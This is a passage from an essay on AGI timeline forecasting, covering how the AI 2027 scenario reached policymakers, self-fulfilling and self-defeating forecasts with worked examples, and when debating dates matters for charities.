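*AI 2027* is a good test because we can partly trace how it reached people in power from public sources. It came out in April 2025. On 15 May the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat released a conversation with Kokotajlo, one of its authors, titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Later that month Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. Asked about a pause, Vance was unsure and worried that China might not pause too.

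Reaching Vance did not persuade him. In September 2026, when the leading AI companies asked for regulation, he compared their request to a Trojan horse and said Americans should not be scared of AI (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo on the plan for a slowdown to 2040, saying that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

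Amodei's September essay had a similar fate, although he had far more power to begin with. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that Altman supported it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), Elon Musk also backed the essay, but President Trump dismissed the appeal a day after it appeared. Trump created his AI task force three weeks later. The essay may have contributed, but so may the employees' letter, the summer's security incidents or the approaching election.

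Credit is hard to divide even with complete records. Suppose five groups campaign for a law that passes by one vote, and each group won over one legislator. Each can truthfully say that the law would have failed without it, so together they claim credit for five laws. If the law had passed by ten votes, no single group would have been necessary, though the campaign as a whole might have been. We also hear about the scenario that a vice president read but not about the many reports that no politician opened, so such stories show that a small group can reach powerful people, but not how often this happens.

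### Forecasts that change what they predict

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Chip companies later built their plans around this trend, because each expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind. Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues recount. Forecasts of early AGI could also be self-fulfilling, by attracting money and talent to AI companies.

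Forecasts of early dates could also start a race between states. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was likely by 2027 and that the survival of the free world depended on who reached superintelligence first. He was also raising money for an investment fund based on this thesis. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that leaders who believe this could justify almost anything to win, as American governments did when fear of communism led them to support coups in Latin America. His doubts about what AI could do have held up poorly, but his warning still applies, and it matters more if the early forecasts are right.

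Politicians can draw different lessons from the same uncertainty about timing. Opening remarks at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing included forecasts of a few years and of decades, and the conclusion that Congress should study AI's effects now. A speaker at the hearing also described AI as a race like the earlier contests over space and nuclear technology.

A forecast can defeat itself as well, if it frightens people into preventing what it predicts. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if nobody expects one, and falls steadily to 10% as the published forecast rises to 100%. A forecaster who announces 40% will then be wrong, because people will take precautions. The forecast that allows for its own effect satisfies

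*p* = 0.4 − 0.3*p*,

which gives *p* ≈ 31%. Now suppose that fear prompts a race instead, so that the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80% as the forecast rises from zero to 100%. The consistent forecast satisfies *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 50%. A forecaster who published 50% would be perfectly accurate, and would have helped to raise the danger from 20%.

Judging a warning afterwards requires knowing what people did about it. For example, a forecaster might be equally likely to be right or wrong about a danger. If the forecaster is right, the chance of disaster is 60% without precautions and 10% with them. If the forecaster is wrong, it is 5% either way. When nobody acts and no disaster follows, the chance that the forecaster was right falls from 50% to 30%. When people do act and no disaster follows, it falls only to 49%, so the lack of a disaster is very weak evidence that the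 forecaster was wrong.

That could become an excuse for any failed prediction. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down beforehand what they expect with and without a response, as the AI Futures Project now does. Lifland estimated Anthropic's training delay at two or three days, so that delay couldn't explain AI arriving five years late.

A forecaster who names a year may mean it as a median or as one plausible scenario, but Ord observes that most people take it as the date when they can start complaining. He expects some of these complaints in 2027. If nothing dramatic happens that year, the public may dismiss later warnings, including those from people who never predicted 2027.

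### When the date is worth arguing about

Some campaigners for a pause think debates about dates waste time. In their view, the danger is already close enough to justify action, and a good policy shouldn't depend on the latest forecast. They have seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse.

They are right about many small revisions, but not about the initial choice of project. A charity that learned the true date could pick the slow project if there was time for it to pay off, and the quick one if only that had time. This would raise the charity's expected value from 1.5 to 1.8 on the first invented forecast, and from 0.7 to 1.1 on the second. Specific forecasts have also persuaded some people outside the field, including officials, to take AI seriously when vaguer warnings had not.

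Real forecasts fall far short of perfect knowledge, and most updates don't change anyone's best option. A charity that begins with chances of 80% and 50% should keep the slow project until the 50% chance falls below about 27%, or even lower if it has already done part of the work. A new model that moves its median by six months is unlikely to lower the chance that far.
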